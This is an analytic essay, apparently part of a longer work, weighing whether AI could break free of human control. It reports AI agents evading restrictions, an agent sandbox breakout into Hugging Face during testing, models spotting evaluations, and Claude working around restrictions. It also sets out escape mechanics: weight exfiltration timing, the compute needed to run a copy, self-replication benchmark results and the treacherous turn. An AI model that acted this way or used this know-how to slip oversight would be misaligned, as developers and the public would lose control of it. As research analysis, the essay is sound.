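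It doesn't vindicate the separate-agent view either. A market can get out of hand, but it doesn't plan to or feign good behavior when regulators are watching, so a fixed rule such as a circuit breaker can work. Fixed rules work less well against something that looks for ways around them, as some AI agents already do. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) mentions OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions on doing so. In getting around restrictions, these agents are more like Leeson than like the market he traded in.

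Some systems thinkers take loss of control very seriously. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that applies the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to AI, describes loss of control more as an unfolding process, or even a vicious circle, than as a single decisive moment. It advises investigators to start with a deployed model and work up through the monitoring around it to the levels above. This approach treats the agent's behaviour as one fault among several, and the others may be easier to fix.

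A system can also be dangerous without leaving its infrastructure. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of controlling it (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Such a system would still be fully embedded in its infrastructure. Christiano separately estimates a one-in-three chance that someone will build one within a year if nobody slows down, but this is a personal judgement.

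So rejecting the language of escape is no reason to worry less about AI. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues, and the same headline reports that increasingly worried researchers want AI development to slow down.

The view still supports a more modest conclusion, that if harm requires a long chain of machines, permissions and decisions, people can step in at many places along it. Narayanan and Kapoor call these places "points of leverage". These points protect people only if someone uses them, and a company racing to release its next model may not do so.

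### Objections to "normal technology", and the replies

Narayanan and Kapoor have attracted most of the criticism, partly because they make the most definite claims. Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI speeds up AI research until humans lose control of the resulting systems. He was surprised that *AI as Normal Technology* hardly discussed this feedback loop, known as recursive self-improvement, which he considers a crux of the disagreement.

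The guide replies that the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside it, so better technical design would not remove them. A brilliant model, for example, would still have to wait for a hospital's ethics committee. The reply is good for medicine, and for self-driving cars, which need roads and a licence. It is weaker for anything done entirely on computers, because an agent needs only an internet connection and a security flaw to break into a website. In a footnote, the guide concedes that its whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

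Alexander also disputed Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. He argued that evolution never selected people for doing well in forecasting contests, so there is little reason to think they have reached the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that by human ability they mean what people can do with training, data and tools, including AI, and not a biological limit. They added that Alexander had mostly talked past them, and they declined to answer him point by point.

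*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that this answer is a trick because it compares AI with a person who has AI. Every improvement in AI then also counts as an improvement in the person, so AI can never win. Chess offers a test of whether the person adds anything. After Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted teams of one person and one computer, and he maintained for years that they beat the strongest computer alone. According to the essay, the person had stopped contributing anything by about 2013.

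Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception, a game in which speed gives machines an unusual advantage. The essay responds with two examples that it says are not a matter of speed. One is predicting the shapes of proteins, where people had stalled at about 40% accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. The other is proving new theorems.

This objection succeeds, because it is useful to call a machine better than a person at a task if the person adds nothing by helping. The objection also bears on control, because Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that someone who has to approve every decision an AI makes may start approving them automatically. A team in which the AI does the work and a person only approves it can still have power, but the person's approval is poor evidence of who is using that power.

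Narayanan and Kapoor are less open to criticism on intelligence and power. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for power, since powerful people who aren't geniuses can hire physicists. It adds that AI will also be able to hire people and other AIs. But hiring takes money, accounts and someone willing to do business, and institutions supply all of these, so the example fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction rather well.

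Another objection is that "slow" does not imply "normal". The essay says that the slowness of institutions is evidence about institutions, and that a transformation can take decades and still be unlike any before it. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast it will get there. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* illustrates the worry with work. People moved to mental work when machines replaced physical labor, but it is hard to see what they would turn to next if machines replaced mental work too.

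Narayanan and Kapoor predict that specifying what AI should do and overseeing it will take up a growing share of people's jobs. In the guide, they deny that the word "normal" sorts technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They say only that we should treat AI as we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, a claim so weak that many readers find it almost tautological. Such a weak claim does not establish whether AI will stay under control, so that conclusion has to rest on their separate and much more contestable argument about safety.

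The last exchange is about probability. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI is more like nuclear war, where no measurement could settle the question because the outcome depends on billions of choices about deployment, on hostile use and on how complex systems behave. Nuclear war seems the better comparison, but it is a strange one for a critic to choose, because it implies, as the embedded view does, that the danger lies in what people and organisations do with AI.

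### How the forecasts have fared

The prediction of slow adoption has held up fairly well. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% said they used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). Software is the main exception. AI's effect on real software engineering seemed modest to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025, but a year later *AI is Not Normal Technology* reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had written about 90% of its own code.

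Recent results cast serious doubt on their prediction about forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. Strictly speaking, the prediction still holds, because the bots have not beaten the professionals. If people are close to the limit of what anyone can foresee, the scores should stay roughly level from now on. If the bots pull ahead in 2027, the prediction will be hard to defend.

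In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that other parts of the framework needed revision. They admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also given too little weight to how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. A year earlier they had said that controlling AI agents did not look particularly hard. They now call it an unsolved problem, though they remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace if companies and governments invest in it.

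Their most damaging admission is that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. The restated thesis held that the risks arise at deployment, so society would have decades to prepare. But OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and no customer had adopted them, so slow adoption gave no protection.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that known methods of control would have prevented that break-in. They also say the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", because the agents were still far from causing serious harm, and bad at covering their tracks, when their behaviour became public. The incidents did give early warning, and companies faced fierce criticism as a result. The claim that the agents were bad at covering their tracks is weaker evidence, because people can judge only the agents they have caught.

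Early, small incidents are also compatible with the opposite view. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe the same months as agents breaking loose, which they see as a step towards the disaster they fear. Both sides' predictions are consistent with a minor break-in, so it is little help in deciding between them.

Of AI Now's claims, its doubts about capability have held up least well. A system that only remixes human work should not be able to settle questions that no human had settled. But in 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and in October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, as Fortnow (2026) described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The institute's claims about ownership have held up much better, since few companies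 could sign computing contracts as large as Anthropic's.

Farrell and Shalizi made no dated forecasts that could be tested in 2026. They think it impossible to predict what will happen when AI meets existing institutions, and would rather map the effects as they appear. Their view therefore can't be refuted, but it also gives little warning of any particular danger.

In a keynote published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan called his framework correct and useful unless and until some discontinuity arrives, such as recursive self-improvement. He and Kapoor had barely mentioned that feedback loop in 2025, but it is now a stated exception to their view. Narayanan still denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

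## Why a self-improving AI might try to break free

The argument that AI could break free usually starts with recursive self-improvement, the exception that Narayanan now allows for. People who make this argument expect AI that improves AI to surpass its makers and then to have reasons to leave them. These are separate claims, and some of the founding texts contain only one of them.

### From *Erewhon* to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

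Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that destroyed its machines after a treatise persuaded people to do so. The narrator translates the treatise in the chapter called *The Book of the Machines*. Its writer fears how fast machines are changing, not any machine that already exists. He says that conscious beings may have existed for twenty million years, but machines have made enormous strides in the last thousand.

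He does not expect a machine to run away. In a later chapter, *The Machines*, he describes with horror the complacent people who think machines will enslave humans too gradually for the two ever to fight, and who don't mind. He also thinks people already depend so heavily on steam that suddenly withdrawing it would cause anarchy. An opponent replies that machines are only "extra-corporeal limbs", such as a spade that lengthens the digger's arm, or a train that is a foot five hundred people can own at once. Butler's novel therefore contains early versions of both the separate-agent view and the embedded view.

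The modern argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers sometimes drop this condition, although most of the dispute about control is about whether it would hold. Good thought that human survival depended on building the machine early.

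In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. He thought such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. He also argued that confinement would fail, and asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the masters' time, so the prisoner could spend years devising "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. Vinge did not think building strict rules into the machine would work either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than unrestricted machines, and competition would favour the unrestricted ones. This argument is about the behaviour of firms and governments, so it would hold even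 if the machines wanted nothing.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considered creating AI inside a simulated world that nothing could leave, which he called a "leakproof" singularity. He concluded that this was impossible, or at least pointless, because people have to observe the system to get any use from it, and anything they observe has already leaked out. The builders would presumably also have some way to give the system more access, and if it could talk to them, it might try to persuade them by describing all the lives it would save. Because a person could decide to let the system out, confinement depends on an institution as well as on a computer.

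The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined these ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, that most goals would give it reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off, and that it might behave well until it was strong enough not to need to. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a much more confident prediction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book includes a story about an AI called Sable that escapes its developer's control and gathers resources before people understand what is happening.

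### Three meanings of "singularity"

On 25 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026) replied in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* that he was wrong. They say the term has a precise meaning, taken from Vinge: machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and improves itself so rapidly that people can no longer predict or control what happens.

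People use the word "singularity" in at least three ways. Some mean that technological change keeps getting faster. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have meant this in the 1950s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized the idea. Others mean a point beyond which nobody can predict events. Vinge wrote that science fiction authors had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Chalmers uses the word mainly for Good's intelligence explosion, which need not make anything infinite or completely unpredictable.

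Chalmers also mentions a stricter sense, in which speed and intelligence become infinite. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on them design the next ones. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. As Chalmers says, the laws of physics rule this out, but they may still allow machines far beyond human ability.

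None of these meanings implies that an AI will escape. Computers became much faster over several decades and remained under their owners' control. A chess player can't predict the next move of a much stronger program, but can still close it. The term "intelligence explosion" describes a growth in ability, not what the resulting systems would do with it. *Against the singularity hypothesis* doesn't include escape in the hypothesis it criticises, which consists of a quantity, a claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that the growth will cause a discontinuity in human history.

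Vinge's essay allows for a singularity without a separate AI that could break free. Besides a superhuman computer, he thought that a large computer network might "wake up" together with its users, or that people might become superhuman through close links with computers. In the last two cases, people would be part of the superhuman intelligence.

### The breakout argument

Getting from a singularity to an escape takes several more steps. The argument has five premises.

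1. *Growth*: AI systems will improve, with AI doing much of the work, until they are far more capable than people.
2. *Aims*: At least one of these systems will have lasting aims that it could pursue better outside its makers' control.
3. *Exit*: That system will be able to get out.
4. *Upkeep*: Once out, it will be able to keep itself running without its makers' consent.
5. *Defence*: People, with whatever AI they still control, will not be able to stop it.

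If all five premises are true, an AI will break free and stay free. The conclusion can't be more probable than the least probable premise. The premises are not independent, though, because a system that had grown far beyond human ability would presumably find it easier to get out, cover its expenses and defeat its pursuers.

Some kinds of escape don't require growth. Robert Morris's program spread across the internet in 1988 with virtually no intelligence. The breakout argument uses growth to explain why the defenders would lose. Exit, upkeep and defence depend largely on practical matters such as computer security and the supply of chips. Growth and aims are more basic, because without them there would be no superhuman system with a reason to leave.

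### Whether each improvement leads to a larger one

Good's argument shows at most that an ultraintelligent machine could build a better machine. It doesn't show by how much. Suppose that one round of improvement raises ability by an amount *g*, and that the gain from each later round is *r* times the gain from the round before. The total gain is then

g + gr + gr² + gr³ + …

If the first round of self-improvement brings a gain of *g* and each later gain is *r* times the one before, then when *r* is less than 1 the gains never add up to more than *g*/(1 − *r*), however many rounds there are. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% improvement followed by 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if these gains compound, the final system is only about 21% better than the first. If every round instead brings another 10%, ability grows a hundredfold in 49 rounds, or in fewer if the percentages rise. Whether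 there is an explosion therefore depends on how the gains change from round to round, and a large gain in one round is weak evidence about that.

Chalmers calls the assumption that the gains keep up a "proportionality thesis". He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument and finds it fairly plausible. He says the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is small on some scales, yet Turing helped to bring about the computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. But Turing also had colleagues, engineers and a government that paid for machines, so the computer can't be credited to his extra ability alone. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treats the subject as a matter of returns on "cognitive reinvestment" and calls it an open problem.

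Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives the condition for an explosion a form that researchers could in principle measure. The model describes the whole process of AI research, including the people and the computers, and it compares two effects of an advance. Better AI makes later research more productive, but every advance also uses up some of the easier discoveries. The ratio between them is

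R = χa/σ

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of this gain that survives review, testing, training and release to reach the next system, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. The effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1, and fades if R is below 1. For example, if an improvement could make later research 30% more productive, but review removes a third of this gain and progress has become 25% harder, then R = *a*χ/σ = (0.3 × 2/3)/0.25 = 0.8.

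The formula does not include the total amount of research. In the basic version of the model, a company that doubles its spending makes faster progress, but R stays the same. Fast progress therefore does not prove self-amplification, and a process that has just become self-amplifying may at first look like ordinary growth.

The time needed to build a new system also limits the speed. However much research a company does, the effect of an improvement can't grow faster than (ln R)/τ, where τ is the delay before the improvement leads to better research. If R is 2 and τ is six months, the effect can at most double every six months. In this model, an explosion within days would require a successor system ready within days.

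Burtsev then runs the model with different strengths of feedback. Each run begins in 2026 and assumes that, without feedback, AGI would arrive in 2050. The 2050 date is loosely based on expert surveys, and the thresholds for AGI and superintelligence are illustrative.

| Scenario | Strength of feedback (*a*) | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
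| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Nobody has measured *a* or σ, so these are not forecasts. In these runs, feedback changes the date of AGI much less than it changes the time people have afterwards. In the smooth scaling run, R never reaches 1, yet superintelligence still arrives about 22 years sooner than without feedback. The growth premise can therefore be true without an explosion. An explosion would mainly leave less time to notice and correct problems.

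In the weak supercriticality run, R starts at 0.75, rises slightly above 1 for a while, and falls below 1 again well before AGI. It falls because the model assumes that any given approach to AI has a limit and progress gets harder as research nears it. A new approach could move the limit and start another burst, so an explosion might stop and start again rather than be a single event.

### Chips, power and other laboratories

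Better software also needs machines to run on. Burtsev therefore requires that a system need no more computing power than the available chips, buildings and electricity can supply. In one set of runs, Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and that the effective supply grows by about 28% a year.

If the world has twice the computing power needed to run AGI when the software for it is ready, the supply would then take almost 16 years to reach the level that superintelligence needs, while the software would be ready in about 12. With eight times the computing power needed for AGI, hardware would cause no delay. With only three quarters of it, AGI itself would arrive about a year late. These numbers are assumptions, and a system that found ways to use less computing power would be less limited by hardware. Still, power stations and chip factories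 take years to build, and their owners can refuse to supply a project. Defenders of the embedded view can therefore fairly argue that physical and institutional limits slow growth.

In the same model, a whole industry can be self-amplifying even when none of its laboratories is, because laboratories learn from one another. Suppose there are two laboratories, and each improvement at one produces 0.6 of a further improvement there and 0.5 at the other. Alone, each has an R of 0.6, so the effect of any advance dies away. But if both improve by one unit, each then gains 0.6 from its own work and 0.5 from the other's, a total of 1.1, so the process grows.

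In that case, a network of companies, researchers and models is improving itself, rather than a single AI, much as Vinge's second kind of singularity included the users of a computer network. Such an explosion could still produce a system that tried to break free. But switching off any one model would not stop the growth, and regulators who watched only for a single laboratory pulling ahead might miss it.

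### How far AI is speeding up AI research

By late 2026 there was considerable evidence that AI was doing a growing share of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Slow steps matter because an idea that waits weeks for someone to fix the serving code can't improve the next system until then. The median researcher also used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, so some of the speed-up comes from OpenAI's spending on computing power.

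OpenAI's leaders evidently take this feedback loop seriously. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. The AI Now Institute might reply that such warnings also serve as advertising. A request for binding rules is harder, though not impossible, to explain that way.

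Stronger evidence comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published its record for this measure in November. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR calculated from this record that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from computing power and data, suggest that it should fall more slowly over time. So the faster fall probably has some cause beyond the expected effect of larger training runs. That cause could be AI-driven research or a few good ideas from people, and the loss data alone are not enough to tell which.

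Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

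These statements don't strictly contradict each other. If research is getting harder, AI help might be a major factor in keeping progress steady without visibly accelerating it. The situation may also have changed between the two statements, or they may reflect different standards for what counts as self-improvement. But Google's index deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it is a measurement and Kavukcuoglu's remark is a general impression.

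Independent measures are mixed too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds an acceleration around the time developers introduced "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. But one of its four metrics, built from unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. Developers were also using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at the time, so even a real acceleration would not show that AI had caused it.

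So it is reasonable to accept that AI systems are quickly becoming more capable and that AI is contributing to this, but nobody has shown that R is above 1. To show that, a laboratory would have to track several generations of systems and find that each improvement in AI's research ability made the next one easier.

### Models that do not learn while running

Riemer and Peter think the growth premise fails for a simpler reason. Today's AI cannot make itself smarter because a model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from what it did. A smarter model requires another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of specialist chips and a lot of energy. Riemer and Peter admit that models help produce training data and write code, but point out that people start every training run.

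All this is true of the systems they describe, and it corrects the common picture of a program that rewrites itself overnight. But Good's argument doesn't require a machine that changes while it runs, because he wrote about machines that design other machines. One model can help build the next, which helps build the one after it, much as a line of bacteria can become resistant to a drug even though no single bacterium can rewrite the genes it was born with to improve itself. Even if people start each round, Burtsev's R can still exceed 1 if they pass on good work efficiently.

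The objection weakens the link between growth and escape more seriously. If improvement happens from one model to the next, the model that helps with the research doesn't become smarter itself and may be replaced. And if each round needs tens of thousands of chips, an AI that left its developer would probably lose the equipment it needed to keep improving. A system whose main goal was to become more capable might therefore have good reasons to stay.

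### Why different goals can lead to the same means

The aims premise rests mainly on instrumental convergence, an idea that Steve Omohundro set out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Bostrom later named. Omohundro argued that a robot whose only goal was to play chess would, unless designed with special care, resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things because they helped it play chess, even if it didn't hate anybody or value its own life.

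If a system chooses the actions it expects to best serve a final goal, it has a reason to keep running and to prevent people from changing that goal. A chess robot can't win games while it is turned off, and it will neglect chess if somebody reprograms it to play draughts. More ability, better technology and more resources usually help too. These means are useful for playing chess, curing cancer and making paperclips, so we can expect systems with very different goals to seek them. The people who run such a system can switch it off, retrain it and limit its resources, which gives it a reason to get out of their control.

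Having a reason to do something is not the same as having enough reason to do it. Suppose that a system fails at its goal if its makers stop it or if they catch it trying to leave, and that otherwise it would do equally well inside or outside. Let *s* be the chance that its makers will stop it before it finishes, and *e* the chance that an attempt to leave would succeed. Leaving is then the better choice only if

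e > 1 − s

A coding agent with a 1% chance of interruption would need to be more than 99% sure of getting away for an attempt to be worthwhile. For most ordinary tasks, it makes more sense to stay and finish the work. But if a system has a goal that its makers would certainly correct once they discovered it, that threshold drops to zero, and any chance of escape is worth taking. Instrumental convergence therefore gives a system reason to break out mainly when its goals already conflict with its makers' goals or extend far beyond the current task.

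The calculation leaves out two things that make escape more attractive. A system that escapes might gain resources its makers would never have given it. It could also behave well while *e* is low and try to escape once *e* has risen, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn".

An AI's wish to keep its goals also works against rapid growth, because building a smarter successor with different goals would be like reprogramming itself to pursue them. Chalmers notes that AI systems might refuse to create successors because doing so is not in their interests, and he thinks a lack of motivation, in people or machines, is the most likely obstacle to a singularity. If so, the more strongly a system wants to keep its goals, the less willing it should be to help with the research that rapid growth depends on. It might still help if it knew how to pass on its goals. A company might also press ahead without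 its cooperation, and the prospect of being replaced would then give the current model another reason to leave.

### Where conflicting aims would come from

Whether machines have goals in any deep sense matters less here than whether they act as if they do, and for how long. Riemer and Peter say that AI agents hold no goals, since the harness stores the goal and feeds it back to the model at every step. But a goal in a prompt can also lead a model to use harmful means. In Riemer and Peter's own account of the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models were trying to solve the test they had been given and found security loopholes on the way. The models were reasoning instrumentally toward a goal that people had supplied. The case gives only very limited support to the aims premise, because a goal that comes from a test gives a model no obvious reason to stay at large once the test is over.

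Yudkowsky and Soares expect lasting aims to come from training. Developers reward a model's behaviour but can't directly choose what it wants, so it may acquire wants that merely coincided with reward. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, yet their descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Even an observer who knew exactly what evolution had rewarded would have had trouble predicting those sweeteners.

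Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a sufficiently intelligent system would see that harmful goals are wrong. Chalmers connects the hope that it would with Immanuel Kant, who thought that a fully rational being would be fully moral. David Hume held that reason can serve almost any desire, and both Chalmers and Bostrom lean towards his view. Since the disagreement isn't settled, it would be unwise to rely on Kant's view for safety.

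Milton Mueller rejects the aims premise in an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. He accepts that the goals a machine learns can differ from those its designers intended, but argues that people notice these gaps and correct them. In a well-known example that supports him, OpenAI trained a program in 2016 to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. Anyone who watched could see the mistake, and the designers could change the reward.

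This reply is strong for failures that people can see, but weaker for a system that behaves differently when it thinks somebody is watching. In November 2026, three researchers published a note with METR that used investigator agents to explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found recent models increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that recognises a test may pass it for that reason alone, and people can correct only the gaps they find. The finding does not mean that models are hiding goals of their own.

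Mueller also wrote in 2025 that behaviour of this sort had not appeared in systems in real use, a claim that now needs qualifying. The Hugging Face break-in hit a real company, but it began in an evaluation, so it is not strictly a counterexample. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) comes closer, because some of the actions it reports on real websites took place while staff were using Claude for their own work. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. These examples show models taking forbidden routes to a goal, but none shows a model in ordinary use trying to leave its developer for purposes of its own, so Mueller's statement still stands to that extent.

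His other objection comes from economics, where people are usually assumed to have diminishing marginal utility, which means that each further unit of a good is worth less to them than the one before. A thirsty person values the first glass of water far more than the tenth and soon turns to something else. Stories such as that of the paperclip machine assume instead that a system will pursue one thing without limit. If machines valued things as people do, they would stop long before they had used up the world's resources.

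Bostrom had already considered a version of this idea. Suppose a machine's goal is to make exactly a million paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain it counted correctly. It might use more resources to check, and then to check the checking, since even a tiny increase in certainty has some value to it. Diminishing returns don't stop such a machine, because it has no other use for its time, whereas people stop drinking water partly because they want other things as well.

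The objection therefore works if a system has many goals, or if its designers penalize it for effort and side effects. Today's language models learn from a vast range of writing and then from many kinds of task, so they are unlikely to behave like the paperclip machine. If a company trained an agent for months on a single measure, such as trading profit, that agent would be much more like it.

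## What an AI would need in order to leave and stay running

Even if months of training on trading profit gave an agent a lasting aim that its developer would correct if they noticed it, the breakout argument would still depend on its premises about exit, upkeep and defence. For those to hold, the agent would have to act outside its sandbox, copy its weights to computers its developer doesn't control, get chips to run them on, earn a steady income to pay for the chips, and survive people's attempts to shut it down. To last without people, it would also have to repair its own machines and make new chips. AI agents have acted outside their sandboxes in the real world, and in tests they have copied models onto other machines. Nobody has documented an AI that copied itself out and then kept itself running.

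### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

News reports use "rogue AI" for different kinds of events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts them into breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means getting into someone else's computers without permission, which criminals have done for decades. Sourbut puts the damage from cybercrime in the trillions of dollars a year but considers it largely manageable, because defenders look for the same weaknesses as attackers and patch them. Breaking out is a sandbox exit. OpenAI's agents did both when they attacked Hugging Face. In October 2026 Sourbut still considered full escape and insider infiltration hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

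To leave a sandbox, an AI needs only a gap in its confinement, such as a network connection left open. It does not need its own money or chips, because its developer is still paying for the computation. This also means the developer can end the episode by stopping the run. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three incidents from the summer at Level 2 of the institute's loss-of-control scale. In each, a model exceeded its boundaries and acted against real systems without authorisation, but it did not have to support itself.

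An AI that causes trouble from inside an organisation may never need to support itself, because the organisation pays for its electricity and repairs. Bollinger and colleagues describe one such threat, institutional compromise, in which an institution deliberately installs an agent that then goes beyond what anyone meant it to do. They think today's AI systems already have the abilities this requires. An agent that escapes and gathers its own resources would need abilities that no system had fully demonstrated as of June 2026. They therefore suggest giving more weight to the institutional threat when deciding what to monitor first.

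### Copying the weights

To exfiltrate itself, an AI needs access to its weights, somewhere to put them, and enough time to move them unnoticed. Most agents don't have access to their weights. When Codex works on a user's laptop, the harness exchanges text with OpenAI's servers and never handles the weights file. An agent that helps engineers inside the company's own computing clusters may be much closer to that file.

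The size of a model's file helps defenders somewhat, because a large file takes time to copy. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each weight occupies one byte. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take a little over two hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, copying would take about nine days, and defenders would have more time to notice.

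The UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that models could copy weights out under simple security arrangements. A leading developer's security should be much better, and there is no public case of a frontier model copying its own weights out of its developer's control. An agent could also use open weights instead of copying out its own, but it would then be running on a different model from the one it started with.

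### Scores on replication tests

AISI's RepliBench tests whether a model can obtain resources, obtain weights, copy a model onto new computers and keep it there. AISI reported that on 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining money and compute, and worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI judged these models unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

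More recent scores are higher. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could complete the whole sequence from break-in to working copy. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. A 27-billion-weight version of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen, small enough to run on a single chip, also reached 33%.

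The 81% figure refers to Opus 4.6 copying the weights of a Qwen model, not its own. A set of instructions spread, running on weights that Alibaba had already published, but Anthropic's model did not. The target computers were also deliberately vulnerable. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said they worried more about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about an AI running out of control by itself.

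Scores from different tests can't be compared directly. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reported success rates of 70% for systems built on two models much weaker than Opus 4, which scored only 6% in the later test, so the tasks must have differed greatly in difficulty. Within the 2025 study, though, success rose with the models' general ability (the correlation was 0.69), which is some reason to expect better models to be better at self-replication too.

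These tests began as a way to reassure people, but they become less reassuring as scores rise, because a low score is more informative than a high one. AISI reasons that a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but does not claim that a model that can do them all could put them together. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect score would not show that a model would try to replicate without being asked.

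### What it costs to run a copy

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, has about a trillion weights. A copy of a model that size needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per weight. Nvidia's H200, a widely used data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes, so eight of them provide 1,128. That leaves about 128 gigabytes for the intermediate results the model stores while it works. A server with eight of these chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, roughly the average consumption of eight American homes.

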